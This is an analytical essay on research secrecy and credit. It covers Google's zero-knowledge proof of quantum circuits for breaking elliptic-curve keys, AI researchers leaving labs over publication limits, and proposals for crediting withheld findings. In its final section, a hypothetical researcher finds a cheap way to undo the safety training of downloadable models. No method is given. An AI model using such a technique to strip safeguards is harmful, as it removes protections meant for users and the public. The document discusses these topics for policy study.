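| The whole attack needs at most 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates, or 1,450 and 70 million | Calculation from the proved figures |
| Fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run it, in about nine minutes after preparation | Estimate that depends on assumptions about future hardware |
| The named authors designed the circuits | Their word |

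The nine-minute figure attracted attention because Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might break a key in time to redirect the money. It is also among the claims that the proof supports least directly. The proof shows that somebody had the circuits by the end of March, but not who designed them or when. The hashes would let the team show later that a particular circuit was the one it had tested. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, the computer scientist Aaronson put "publish" in quotation marks when he described what Google had done.

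### A false proof that passed

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's checking software accepted the proof, although the circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates and broke a basic rule of quantum computing. The company had found mistakes in the program that simulated the circuit and counted its parts, as it explains in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. The mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs was sound. Google corrected the program, and the record of the revised paper by Babbush and colleagues, dated 15 April, mentions the correction.

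Trail of Bits stressed that its result did not affect Google's scientific claims. But until the repair, a valid proof could not by itself establish that anyone had a good circuit. The false proof was easy to recognize because it claimed zero gates. A cheat who claimed a modest improvement on Google's figures would have been much harder to catch, because nobody could have distinguished the proof from a genuine one. Without a circuit to check for anything odd, as a referee could, readers depend on the programmers having made no serious mistakes.

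Trail of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for using it. Keegan Ryan, who found them, got credit in the ordinary way, including public congratulations from Gidney. Trail of Bits also argued that a zero-knowledge proof cannot replace eventual disclosure. Such a proof can show defenders that they need to act, but other researchers can't learn from a hidden method or improve it.

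### Matched within about two months

On 1 June 2026 André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, released the full design and code for circuits nearly the same size as Google's. The circuits, described in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. They gave correct answers on 10,000 random inputs.

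Schrottenloher got the main idea from the Google team's earlier work. The part of adding points that takes the most resources is a multiplication, which earlier designs did with a version of Euclid's method for finding common divisors, keeping all the intermediate numbers. The team had described a more efficient way in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, published some months before its announcement. The circuit runs Euclid's method once, keeps only a compact list of the steps it took, then replays the list to get the result. Gidney wrote that his colleagues knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading their previous papers and putting "two and two together", and that they had not expected it to last the year.

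Gidney gave three reasons to expect such secrets to fail even when nobody has published the key idea. The announcement draws people to the problem, and he cited a contest that someone was organising because of the paper. Knowing that a solution exists makes it much easier to find. Criminals and hostile governments can also learn from the proof exactly whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly." After two months, his article thus rejected the practice that two of his co-authors had asked other teams to copy.

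His first two reasons are plausible, but this case is a poor test of them. Nobody outside the secret agencies knew that Cocks's method existed, and outsiders took about four years to find it. They matched Google's method two months after Google announced it. The announcement may explain some of the difference, but Google had also published the main ingredient, and many more people now work on such problems. A Chinese group released a related method only days after Google's announcement, so it must have been working on the problem already. Schrottenloher's work was not strictly an independent rediscovery, because he knew what size of circuit to aim for and whose papers to read.

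His version let anyone run the code, which the proof did not. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argued that security teams could now rely on the figures as a result. Ivezic's consulting firm sells advice on the quantum threat, but the figures have support apart from his argument, since two teams with different circuits had reached almost the same resource estimate and one of them had published its code.

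### Who gets the credit

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that soon went further, in which more than a hundred people, many using AI agents, competed to shrink a point-addition circuit. A program checked each entry, and the organisers published the successful ones so that others could build on them. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored both this paper and Google's.

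| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates for one addition | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewer gates | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Long and colleagues | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

The contest circuit in the table is the best entry as of 26 July, adapted for use in a full attack. Long and colleagues do not claim that it beats Google's circuits outright, because the teams count resources differently. The circuit was right on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs, which is good enough for Shor's algorithm. But a circuit with that error rate would make about 17 mistakes on average in Google's 9,024 tests, and would have about a one in 30 million chance of passing them all.

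The Google team is still credited with reaching the result first. Schrottenloher and the contest's authors both measure their circuits against the March figures, and Gidney could congratulate Schrottenloher on being "the first to match our circuits" because those figures were public. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson had published no comparable claim when the American papers appeared. The proof also gave outsiders a reason to believe the Google team's claim, whereas readers had to take Arnon's on trust.

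Credit for the method has gone mainly to published work. Long and colleagues attribute the technique of recording and replaying Euclid's steps to the earlier open paper by Tanuj Khattar and others. Khattar also co-wrote the March paper, so the same team benefits, but only because it published the idea before it began keeping secrets. Anyone who needs a working design now turns to Schrottenloher or the contest. If the hidden circuits contain another trick that nobody else has found, its inventor has not yet been credited.

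## Does missing credit push AI researchers to publish? 2016–2026

If scientists want credit as much as Merton thought, those who get none for a withheld finding should want to publish it or move to an employer who allows papers. AI companies are a good place to test this, because they employ thousands of people who trained as academics, and some of these companies now withhold more research than they used to. Many AI researchers want to publish, and a few have changed jobs partly because their employers made it difficult. It is much harder to show that missing credit was the reason, since researchers may also object that secrecy slows science down, or leave for better pay.

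### What scientists give up in order to publish

Economists have tried to measure how much scientists value publishing by looking at the pay they turn down for it. Comparing salaries across scientists can mislead, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) avoided this problem by collecting the job offers received by biologists finishing postdocs and comparing each person's offers with one another.

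Stern found that employers more committed to open science offered the same person less, even when he left out university jobs. The result depended critically on comparing each person's offers with one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong candidate can choose between $100,000 at a company that allows papers and $115,000 at one that doesn't, while a weaker candidate's only offer is $90,000 from a secretive company. The strong candidate would give up $15,000 to publish, but comparing the $100,000 offer with the weaker candidate's would make it look as if companies that allow papers pay more.

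For *The Price of Silence*, an early account of their research, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that differed only in how much they let staff publish. Someone who would take $90,000 if allowed to publish and $100,000 if not wants $10,000 to give up publishing. Their later study, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), covered more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Almost no salary would persuade some of them to give up publishing, but more than a third of those most likely to look for jobs in industrial research would do so for no extra pay.

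The price was higher for people who wanted recognition from their peers, but also for those who wanted to contribute to society, so credit is only one reason for wanting to publish. It was also higher for scientists who thought themselves very able or had trained at top universities, so the people most likely to make important discoveries may be the hardest to keep from publishing. However, the questions were hypothetical, and most respondents had no secret discovery to lose credit for.

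Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry wrote on average 65% fewer papers a year, and earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. The top 1% in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, against $392,000 for the top 1% in universities.

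These researchers evidently accepted publishing fewer papers, although the records cannot show whether their employers stopped them or they turned to other work. They also obtained more than six times as many patents, which carry the inventor's name, so some of them replaced one kind of public credit with another. The earnings figures end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT made AI companies compete much harder.

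Secrecy can also discourage researchers from leaving. Sauermann and Roach point out that some scientists accept lower pay to publish because papers will get them a better job later. Those who cannot publish may therefore stay where they are, even if they resent the secrecy.

### Apple allows papers

Apple used to ban its AI researchers from publishing, to protect secrets that might go into future products. In December 2016 its director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced at a conference in Barcelona that they could now publish some of their work. He said the aim was to attract and keep talented people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016).

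The previous month Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, had told reporters that Apple's secrecy could make it harder to hire the best people, and that he recruited researchers by offering them the chance to publish. Business Insider reported his remarks in *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*. LeCun was competing for the same recruits, so he had an interest in saying this, but Fortune (2016) also reported that the ban had hurt Apple's hiring and made some people doubt that its research was at the forefront. Apple's first paper, on training image-recognition software with artificial pictures, came out that month.

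Apple changed its publication policy because researchers wanted to publish, and it gave that as its reason. The pressure came mainly from people who might refuse to join, so it can't be measured by counting resignations. Apple still decided which work to release, so its researchers could not necessarily publish whatever they discovered.

### DeepMind's stricter rules

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, moved in the opposite direction by vetting papers more strictly, the Financial Times reported in spring 2025. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Managers held some papers back for up to six months and refused to release others, including any with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models. Sherwood News' *Google's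 DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that managers held back work showing that Google's models performed worse, and work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models.

One of the scientists told the newspaper, "If you're not allowed to publish, that's a career killer for a researcher." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which repeats the quotation, says the restrictions were the direct reason some staff left. The quotation is the plainest statement from inside an AI company that missing career credit matters, but it comes from one anonymous person. Another former scientist complained instead that the company now cared more about its product and less about research for the public good. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research.

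In a crowded field, a researcher can lose priority by delaying publication even six months. If the average wait for rediscovery is four years, as in the earlier example, the chance that someone else finds a result within six months is about 12%. If the average wait is one year, the chance is 39%. A scientist who applies for jobs during the delay also has one paper fewer to show, even if nobody else has found the result.

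### Where DeepMind's leavers went

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Three competitors took 60% of those who had left in the past year:

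| Company | Share of DeepMind's leavers | Arrivals for each departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Meta | 21% | 3 (2025) | |
| OpenAI | 14% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| DeepMind | | about 2 (mid-2026) | 27% |

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's position had worsened as it tightened its publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of its main attractions. But the ratio of arrivals to departures can also fall because a laboratory hires fewer people, even if its staff are no more eager to leave. A laboratory that loses 50 people a year has a ratio of 12 to one if it hires 600 and two to one if it hires 100. The ratios at Anthropic and OpenAI partly reflect how fast they are growing.

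Where the researchers went also fits the claim poorly. If missing credit were the main reason for leaving, we would expect many to have gone to universities or to companies that publish freely. Anthropic, the most popular destination, does not publish its work on training models, and OpenAI has kept some of its most important methods secret. Nolan does not say how many of the remaining 40% went to universities. Some of the best-known researchers who left founded companies, including David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

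Several of the departing researchers had already received plenty of credit. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic in June 2026. The main AlphaFold paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind moved most of the 29 to other work, some of it related to Gemini, in the year to July 2026. A change in what they were allowed to work on explains their departures better than a lack of recognition, though they may also have worried about credit for their next discovery.

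Five current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures: rivals' cash offers, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier that month on stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout at the laboratory. Schneier, in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Most scientists value being able to publish at far less than that.

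DeepMind's stricter rules came after its 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google research group. According to ITdaily, the merger also gave teams working on Gemini more resources than teams doing research. A researcher who left afterwards might have wanted to publish, to choose his own problems or to work for a company that seemed to be winning. All three changed at about the same time, so the totals don't show which of these reasons led researchers to leave.

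### Carlini's reasons for leaving

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can defeat AI systems, left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at Google. He published his reasons, which makes his case more informative than the anonymous ones. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, until he could no longer do the work he thought most important. He acknowledged that outsiders might think he had been publishing "just fine", but wrote that he had managed it only by forcing his way through whatever the rules said.

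In his letter, Carlini argued that research on security flaws should be open by default, because nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe and people need to learn from one another. He also wanted scientific papers to state what is true without hedging like a legal brief. He did not complain about missing credit, and he already had a long list of papers and a reputation that let him choose among employers. A researcher who cared only about openness would have written much the same letter, but people don't readily admit in public that they want credit.

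His choice of employer supports this reading. He had possible funders for a non-profit he considered starting, and he briefly considered applying for a university post. Either might have given him more freedom to publish than a company would. He chose Anthropic because he could influence the design of large models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising, and he could easily leave if the job went badly. He wrote that Anthropic published its safety research but not its work on training models and designing products. He admitted receiving assurances that other recruits might not get.

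Carlini called it a huge privilege to be able to leave a good job over something he found "mildly annoying". Younger researchers with few papers lose more from a publication ban but have less power to resist it, and are probably less likely to explain their decisions in public. Carlini's letter therefore shows that publishing restrictions can drive away a leading researcher, but gives little idea of how many less famous ones accept them.

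### OpenAI's reasoning method and DeepSeek's paper

OpenAI lost public credit for a method by keeping it secret. In September 2024 it released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good results, but did not publish the details. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to keep a competitive advantage. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper explaining its training.

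DeepSeek's program gave R1 problems with answers that a computer could check, and had it try each one several times. It then scored each attempt against the others:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes attempts like the correct one more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. Because the attempts are compared with each other, there is no need to train a second model to judge them, and nobody has to write out examples of good reasoning. R1 learned habits such as checking its own work.

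*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, who thought almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Because o1 was public, OpenAI is still known for releasing the first prominent model of this kind, but DeepSeek gets the credit for the published method.

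The independence of DeepSeek's work is disputed. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but conceded that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained AI-generated text. One referee, Lewis Tunstall, could not be certain but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the training method worked without such help.

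DeepSeek earned credit for its recipe, which it could not have learned by copying answers, though copying could have made the recipe look more effective than it was. In January 2025 Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, publicly congratulated DeepSeek on independently finding some of the core ideas behind o1. He was claiming priority for his colleagues without revealing their method. His message gave no sign that losing the credit had made anyone at OpenAI want to publish the recipe.

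### Aaronson's unpublished watermark

Aaronson, the computer scientist who had put quotation marks around Google's "publishing" of its circuits, lost some credit for a method of his own, but his employer was not mainly to blame. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, he was a professor at the University of Texas spending a year at OpenAI. In 2022 he proposed a way to hide a signal in a language model's text that would later show where the text came from. It works like this:

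1. The model gives each possible next word a probability, p.
2. A function combines a secret key with the preceding few words and gives each possible word a random-looking number, r, between 0 and 1.
3. The program chooses the word with the largest value of r^(1/p).

Suppose one word has a probability of 0.8 and gets the number 0.5, while another has a probability of 0.2 and gets 0.9. The first scores 0.5^1.25, or about 0.42, and the second scores 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the program picks the less likely word. Over many random numbers, it picks each word with exactly the probability the model assigned, but the chosen words tend to have high numbers. Someone with the key can work out each word's number, r, and average −ln(1 − r) over the text. The average is about 1 for ordinary writing and higher for watermarked text.

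Aaronson described the idea in a public lecture that November. Two months later, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland released a different method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Their program marks a random set of words as "green" before the model chooses each word, and makes the model slightly more likely to use them. If half of all words are green, a 200-word text written without the watermark should contain about 100, give or take 7, and a count of 140 would occur by chance less than once in ten million texts.

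Others could cite a paper by the Maryland group but only a lecture by Aaronson. In February 2023 Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, described the company's own watermark to the New York Times by comparing it to the Maryland one, according to the extract in Language Log's *Watermarking text?*. Specialists still knew of Aaronson's work. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), which proposed a third method, named him beside the Maryland group and argued that both schemes could visibly bias a model's text. Aaronson was also an invited speaker at a workshop on watermarking at a leading AI conference (Aaronson 2025).

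When Anthropic began to watermark its models' output in 2026, it credited Aaronson, although it used a scheme based on Google's. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson writes that Google's scheme was based on his, and that his proposal was the first for language models as far as he knows. He adds, "I shirked my duty by never publishing a paper about it". By the time he sat down to write one, the field seemed to have absorbed the idea and moved on.

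OpenAI held back the tool, partly for commercial reasons. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024, in a passage quoted by Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, that the detector had been ready for about a year while staff argued over releasing it. In surveys described by the newspaper and discussed by Willison (2024), people around the world supported such a tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT's users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Aaronson still explained his idea. He was free to publish it, but missing credit did not push him to, perhaps because he already had a permanent post and other researchers knew the idea was his.

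### Findings withheld as dangerous

Apple, DeepMind and OpenAI kept back research mainly to protect their products, their reputations or their lead. None of the researchers who complained said that a company had silenced them because a result was too dangerous. The closest case was at DeepMind, where managers blocked papers on vulnerabilities that attackers might have used against other companies' AI systems. According to ITdaily, though, the managers worried that the papers would look hostile.

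In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-2 but held back the full-sized version, because people might use it to produce misleading text in bulk. This is the best-known early case of an AI company withholding something for fear of misuse. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built a copy and would release it, then changed his mind after discussions with OpenAI staff and others. That August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, released their own copy to show how easily others could make one. OpenAI released its full model in November. Its researchers already had their names on the paper, so they didn't need to release the model to get credit.

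Gidney agreed to withhold a quantum computing result because of its hazards, but later turned against such withholding. Missing credit can hardly have been the reason, because Google's announcement had already credited him with the result. Carlini had resigned from Google over restrictions on publishing, but in 2026 he was the first named author of Anthropic's article on Claude Mythos Preview, which withheld most of the software flaws it reported. He accepted these restrictions, which had a deadline and left his name on the article.

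Two researchers are far too few to settle how people react to this kind of secrecy, but Sauermann and Roach's results suggest that the reaction would depend on why a researcher wants to publish. Someone who publishes to help society can accept withholding a dangerous result, because that also helps society, but someone who wants recognition loses as much of it as he would over a trade secret. Researchers who suspect that a company's real motive is commercial also have less reason to cooperate.

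### People who stay, and the pressure from those who don't

Many scientists choose secret work and stay in it. Cocks said that nobody joined GCHQ for public recognition. Anthropic keeps its training methods secret, yet in 2025 it hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left. DeepMind also still hires more than it loses. Some of these people never cared much about papers, like the third of Sauermann and Roach's likely recruits who would give up publishing for no extra pay. Others may value the pay, the computers or the chance to shape an important system more than they mind the secrecy.

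Their staying is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who mind secrecy most avoid secretive employers or leave them, and those who remain mind it least. A manager who asked only current staff would conclude that publishing hardly mattered. Sauermann and Roach pointed out that companies that hire people who mind secrecy least could keep their results secret without paying extra for silence, but might end up with less able scientists.

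The researchers who do object have seldom revealed a secret without permission. Joliot was still free to publish when he refused to join Szilard's pact in 1939. Fugate and his colleagues spent about three years persuading officials to release laser guide stars. AI researchers have turned down jobs, argued with company reviewers, spoken anonymously to newspapers and resigned. Resigning does not release the withheld finding, because the former employer keeps it and the researcher usually must still keep it confidential. It can still lead to independent rediscovery, because the researcher brings their skills and sense of which problems are worth solving to a new employer.

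### What data would settle the question

An AI company could learn most from its own records of which papers reviewers approved, delayed or blocked, and which researchers left. If researchers were more likely to leave after a paper was blocked, that would be much better evidence than a company-wide trend. But researchers with blocked papers might differ from the rest, for instance by working on the most valuable projects and getting the best outside offers. An analyst could reduce this problem by comparing researchers whose papers happened to go to strict reviewers with those whose papers went to lenient ones.

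The effect would have to be large to be detectable at a single company. If 10% of researchers leave in a normal year and having a paper blocked raises that to 15%, even a simple comparison would need about 700 researchers with a blocked paper and 700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Several companies would probably have to pool their records.

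Nobody could tell from those records whether the researchers had wanted credit or openness. A survey like Sauermann and Roach's could have AI researchers choose between two invented jobs. One employer would publish their work without their names, and the other would keep it secret but tell outside hiring committees who had done it. People who chose the first job over the second would care more about openness than about credit. The survey could also compare the pay that people demanded when the secrecy was commercial and when it was a precaution against misuse.

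Publication records could help check what researchers say about why they left. Someone who resigned to publish should write more papers in the next job, or at least write about subjects the old employer had blocked. Outsiders can already count the papers, but they would need the old employer's help to learn what it had blocked. It might refuse, because a list of blocked papers would show competitors what it was working on.

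## Ways to credit AI researchers for findings they may not publish

AI organisations have been writing rules for withholding dangerous research since 2018. The rules mostly cover who may know a secret and who may release it, and do little for the career of the person who made the discovery. Two proposals from 2026 contain more of what that person would need, although they were written for other purposes. Combined with methods that physicists, codebreakers and software researchers have already tried, they could make a full scheme for credit.

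### What AI organisations have tried

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI, asked whether researchers should share some results only with a fixed group of trusted people and organisations. Szilard had suggested much the same for nuclear physics in 1935. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on making advanced AI safe, adopted a stricter rule. Its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in *2018 update our new research directions* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep most results inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because doing so would help safety.

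Soares feared that ideas for making AI safe might also help others build powerful AI faster, and thought nobody could tell in advance which ideas would. He also wrote that researchers had been shying away from promising ideas because they worried about where those ideas might lead. Researchers reported that they could think more freely in MIRI's closed sessions, where the understanding was that nobody would share what they heard.

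Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and would face unspecified "social costs". These drawbacks mostly affect the institute. He warned applicants that the job was "a pretty terrible deal if all you wanted was a job", but his reason was that working on global risks is seldom relaxing. He did not explain how people who left could show a new employer what they had done. He recognised that others might find a withheld result independently, but counted this as duplicated effort and did not mention lost credit.

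Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the experiment because it would generate data on the consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a participant's later account, provides a little of that data. Kwa's group had feared that its way of thinking would spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI and speed up the company's work. He came to believe that the group had too little evidence for this and should have shared more. When its members talked to another researcher, he pointed out several problems with their work. Secrecy had therefore deprived them of criticism as well as credit, though one person's recollection cannot show how common this was at MIRI.

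The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and campaign groups, came closer to addressing credit in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The white paper makes six recommendations to researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals. The fourth is that managers should commend researchers who identify harm that could follow from research. Such praise would reward foreseeing a danger, which is only part of what researchers do when they find a dangerous result and agree to withhold it. The white paper focuses on the point of publication, so most of the people it addresses would still have a paper to show.

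Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) describes how the London AI safety company handles its own secrets. Conjecture classes each project as secret, private or public. A document for each secret project lists everyone who knows about it, and one coordinator has access to all of them. The company dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose. It also tried to protect staff from the social effects of secrecy. They should lose "zero social capital" by keeping a secret, and managers told them that access to one was no sign of status.

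These rules may stop secrecy from damaging a researcher's standing among colleagues, but they do not give anyone credit for a discovery. Conjecture also asked staff to discuss secret projects aloud rather than in writing when possible. That makes leaks less likely, but it leaves fewer dated documents to prove who found what. The list of people who know a secret is a poor substitute for those documents, since it includes people who contributed nothing. The company considered giving everyone some work that wasn't secret, to protect their mental health. That would probably help their careers more than any other idea in the policy, because they would have other work to publish.

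Other companies reveal less. In a LessWrong forum thread about which organizations other than Conjecture had public policies of this kind, one poster quoted Anthropic as saying that it weighs each release separately and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. The poster noted that the procedure did not seem very public, so it is hard to know whether it covers credit.

### Proposals from 2026

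*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of practice with four levels of disclosure. Researchers publish everything at the first level, remove the dangerous details at the second, and show those details only to vetted outsiders at the third. At the fourth, they publish the fact that they are withholding something and the reason, then release the material once the risk has fallen.

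A committee would decide on each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and usually an outside expert. They would have to write down who could misuse the result and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether milder precautions would work, which level of restriction they had chosen, and when they would reconsider it. A restriction missing any of these should not be approved. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and a second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then review the decision. These rules would make it harder for a company to keep a result secret for commercial reasons by claiming it was dangerous.

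A public log would list the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering and the names of the committee members who signed. Navaie wants the names included so that the members can be held to account. The log would also show roughly when the finding was made and name one of the people behind it, because the lead researcher sits on the committee. Junior colleagues might not be named. Navaie also asks for career credit, but for people who find flaws in published work or repeat other people's experiments.

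The case for rewarding them is strong. Navaie examined ten published AI safety papers, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attack on its main claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified the papers. Still, if these papers are at all typical, a secret finding that three outsiders had repeated would have been checked more than most published ones.

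Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, note that companies publish claims that their models are safe but often withhold the evidence. They propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accept such a claim at full strength only if the evidence is public. If publishing the evidence would be dangerous, a panel of five to seven independent academics and staff of government AI institutes would examine it in confidence. The panel would publicly state whether the evidence was adequate, and an accepted paper would carry the label "Confidentially Reviewed". If nobody outside the company could see the evidence, a paper could mention the claim but not base its main conclusions on it.

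This arrangement would preserve more credit than the others, because the researchers would get a dated conference paper with their names on it. It would start small, with a trial of at most five papers a cycle. But it covers claims that a model is safe, which can be published with little risk even if the tests behind them can't. A researcher who finds a dangerous method may have no harmless claim to publish. The panel could examine such a finding in the same way, but the conference would need to accept something much shorter than a paper.

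*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a situation in which governments limit some kinds of AI research. It suggests that authorities check results before publication and that organisations declare that they have complied. An official would therefore have seen the withheld result, but the declaration would only confirm compliance, so it would not help a researcher looking for a job.

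| Policy or proposal | Date | Authorship | Checking | Career credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, for MIRI | None | None | Colleagues | None |
| Conjecture | None | List of people who know the secret | Project members, with trusted outsiders consulted before public release | None |
| Navaie | Public log | Lead researcher, as a committee member | Vetted outsiders | For finding flaws and repeating experiments |
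| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Date of the paper | Names on the paper | Confidential panel | A labelled conference paper |

### One finding in a full scheme

Suppose Ruth, a researcher at an AI company, finds a cheap way to undo the safety training of any downloadable model. Tomas, an engineer, writes the software, and Joan, an intern, runs the experiment that shows why the method works. Delaying publication by 90 days, as is usual for software flaws, would not help, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. The company's hazard review decides to withhold the method.

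Ruth, Tomas and Joan first agree on an author list to protect authorship. They then write a statement with a sentence on what each of them did, and all three sign the statement. They should do this while they remember the details and before anyone knows how valuable the finding will be. A byline alone would not show who did what. Soares explained that his name on MIRI's announcement meant that he endorsed it and had written some of it, while colleagues had helped develop the ideas. If the three cannot agree, each can write a separate statement, and the disagreement becomes part of the record.

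They put the signed list into a report on the finding. So that the date can be proved later, the company makes a hash commitment to the report and sends the resulting code to an outside register, which publishes the code the same day. The company also gives the register an encrypted copy of the report. In 1997 GCHQ released only retyped copies of its inventors' reports. With a copy in the register, Joan would not have to rely on her former employer to find the report or release it unchanged.

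Three reviewers approved by both the company and the register then check the finding. They visit the company, run the method on a computer with no outside connection, using models they choose, and take no copies away. Their report covers whether the method works, whether anyone has already published it, and how it compares with work that leading conferences accept. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest safeguards that would suit these reviewers, including fixed terms, a log of who has seen what, and a rule against judging anyone they have worked with in the past five years. Companies already allow some access of this kind. For example, Anthropic has committed to giving outside reviewers private versions of its reports on its models' risks.

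The number of reviewers matters because each one might leak the secret. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, there is only a 21% chance that all of them will. At the same rate, the chance is 86% for three reviewers and 70% for seven. Three is a reasonable compromise for most findings, since a single reviewer could more easily make a mistake or favour a friend.

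Joan's internship ends, and she applies for jobs. She now needs career credit outside the company, which an attestation can give her. The hazard committee approves the wording, and the reviewers sign it with their own names. It might read:

> We repeated the main experiment from an unpublished study of language models and found that the method works. We think a leading conference would have accepted the study. Joan Marsh designed and ran the experiment that explained the result.

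A prospective employer can ask the register whether the attestation is genuine and can call a reviewer, who may discuss Joan's skill but not the method. Unlike a weapons scientist's former colleagues, Joan's reviewers can say how good the work was and which part of it was hers. They also do not work for her employer.

Ruth and Tomas stay at the company, so their career credit depends mainly on internal promotion. The company lets at least one member of its promotion committee read the report, and tells the committee to count the finding as it would a paper at a leading conference. The codebreakers' prizes also gave recognition inside their agencies, but a promotion is visible outside too, because the job title appears on a CV.

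The committee sets a date for reconsidering release, which protects the credit that only publication can bring, including the attention of people who build on the work. Without a rule limiting extensions, the committee could keep postponing release, as officials can with American secrecy orders. Ruth's company might have to release the method after a year unless it can give current reasons not to, and a new committee might have to approve any second extension. A fixed deadline for every finding would be too simple. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites a warning by Shevlane and Dafoe against copying software security's disclosure rules wholesale into AI, because publication helps attackers more in some fields than in others.

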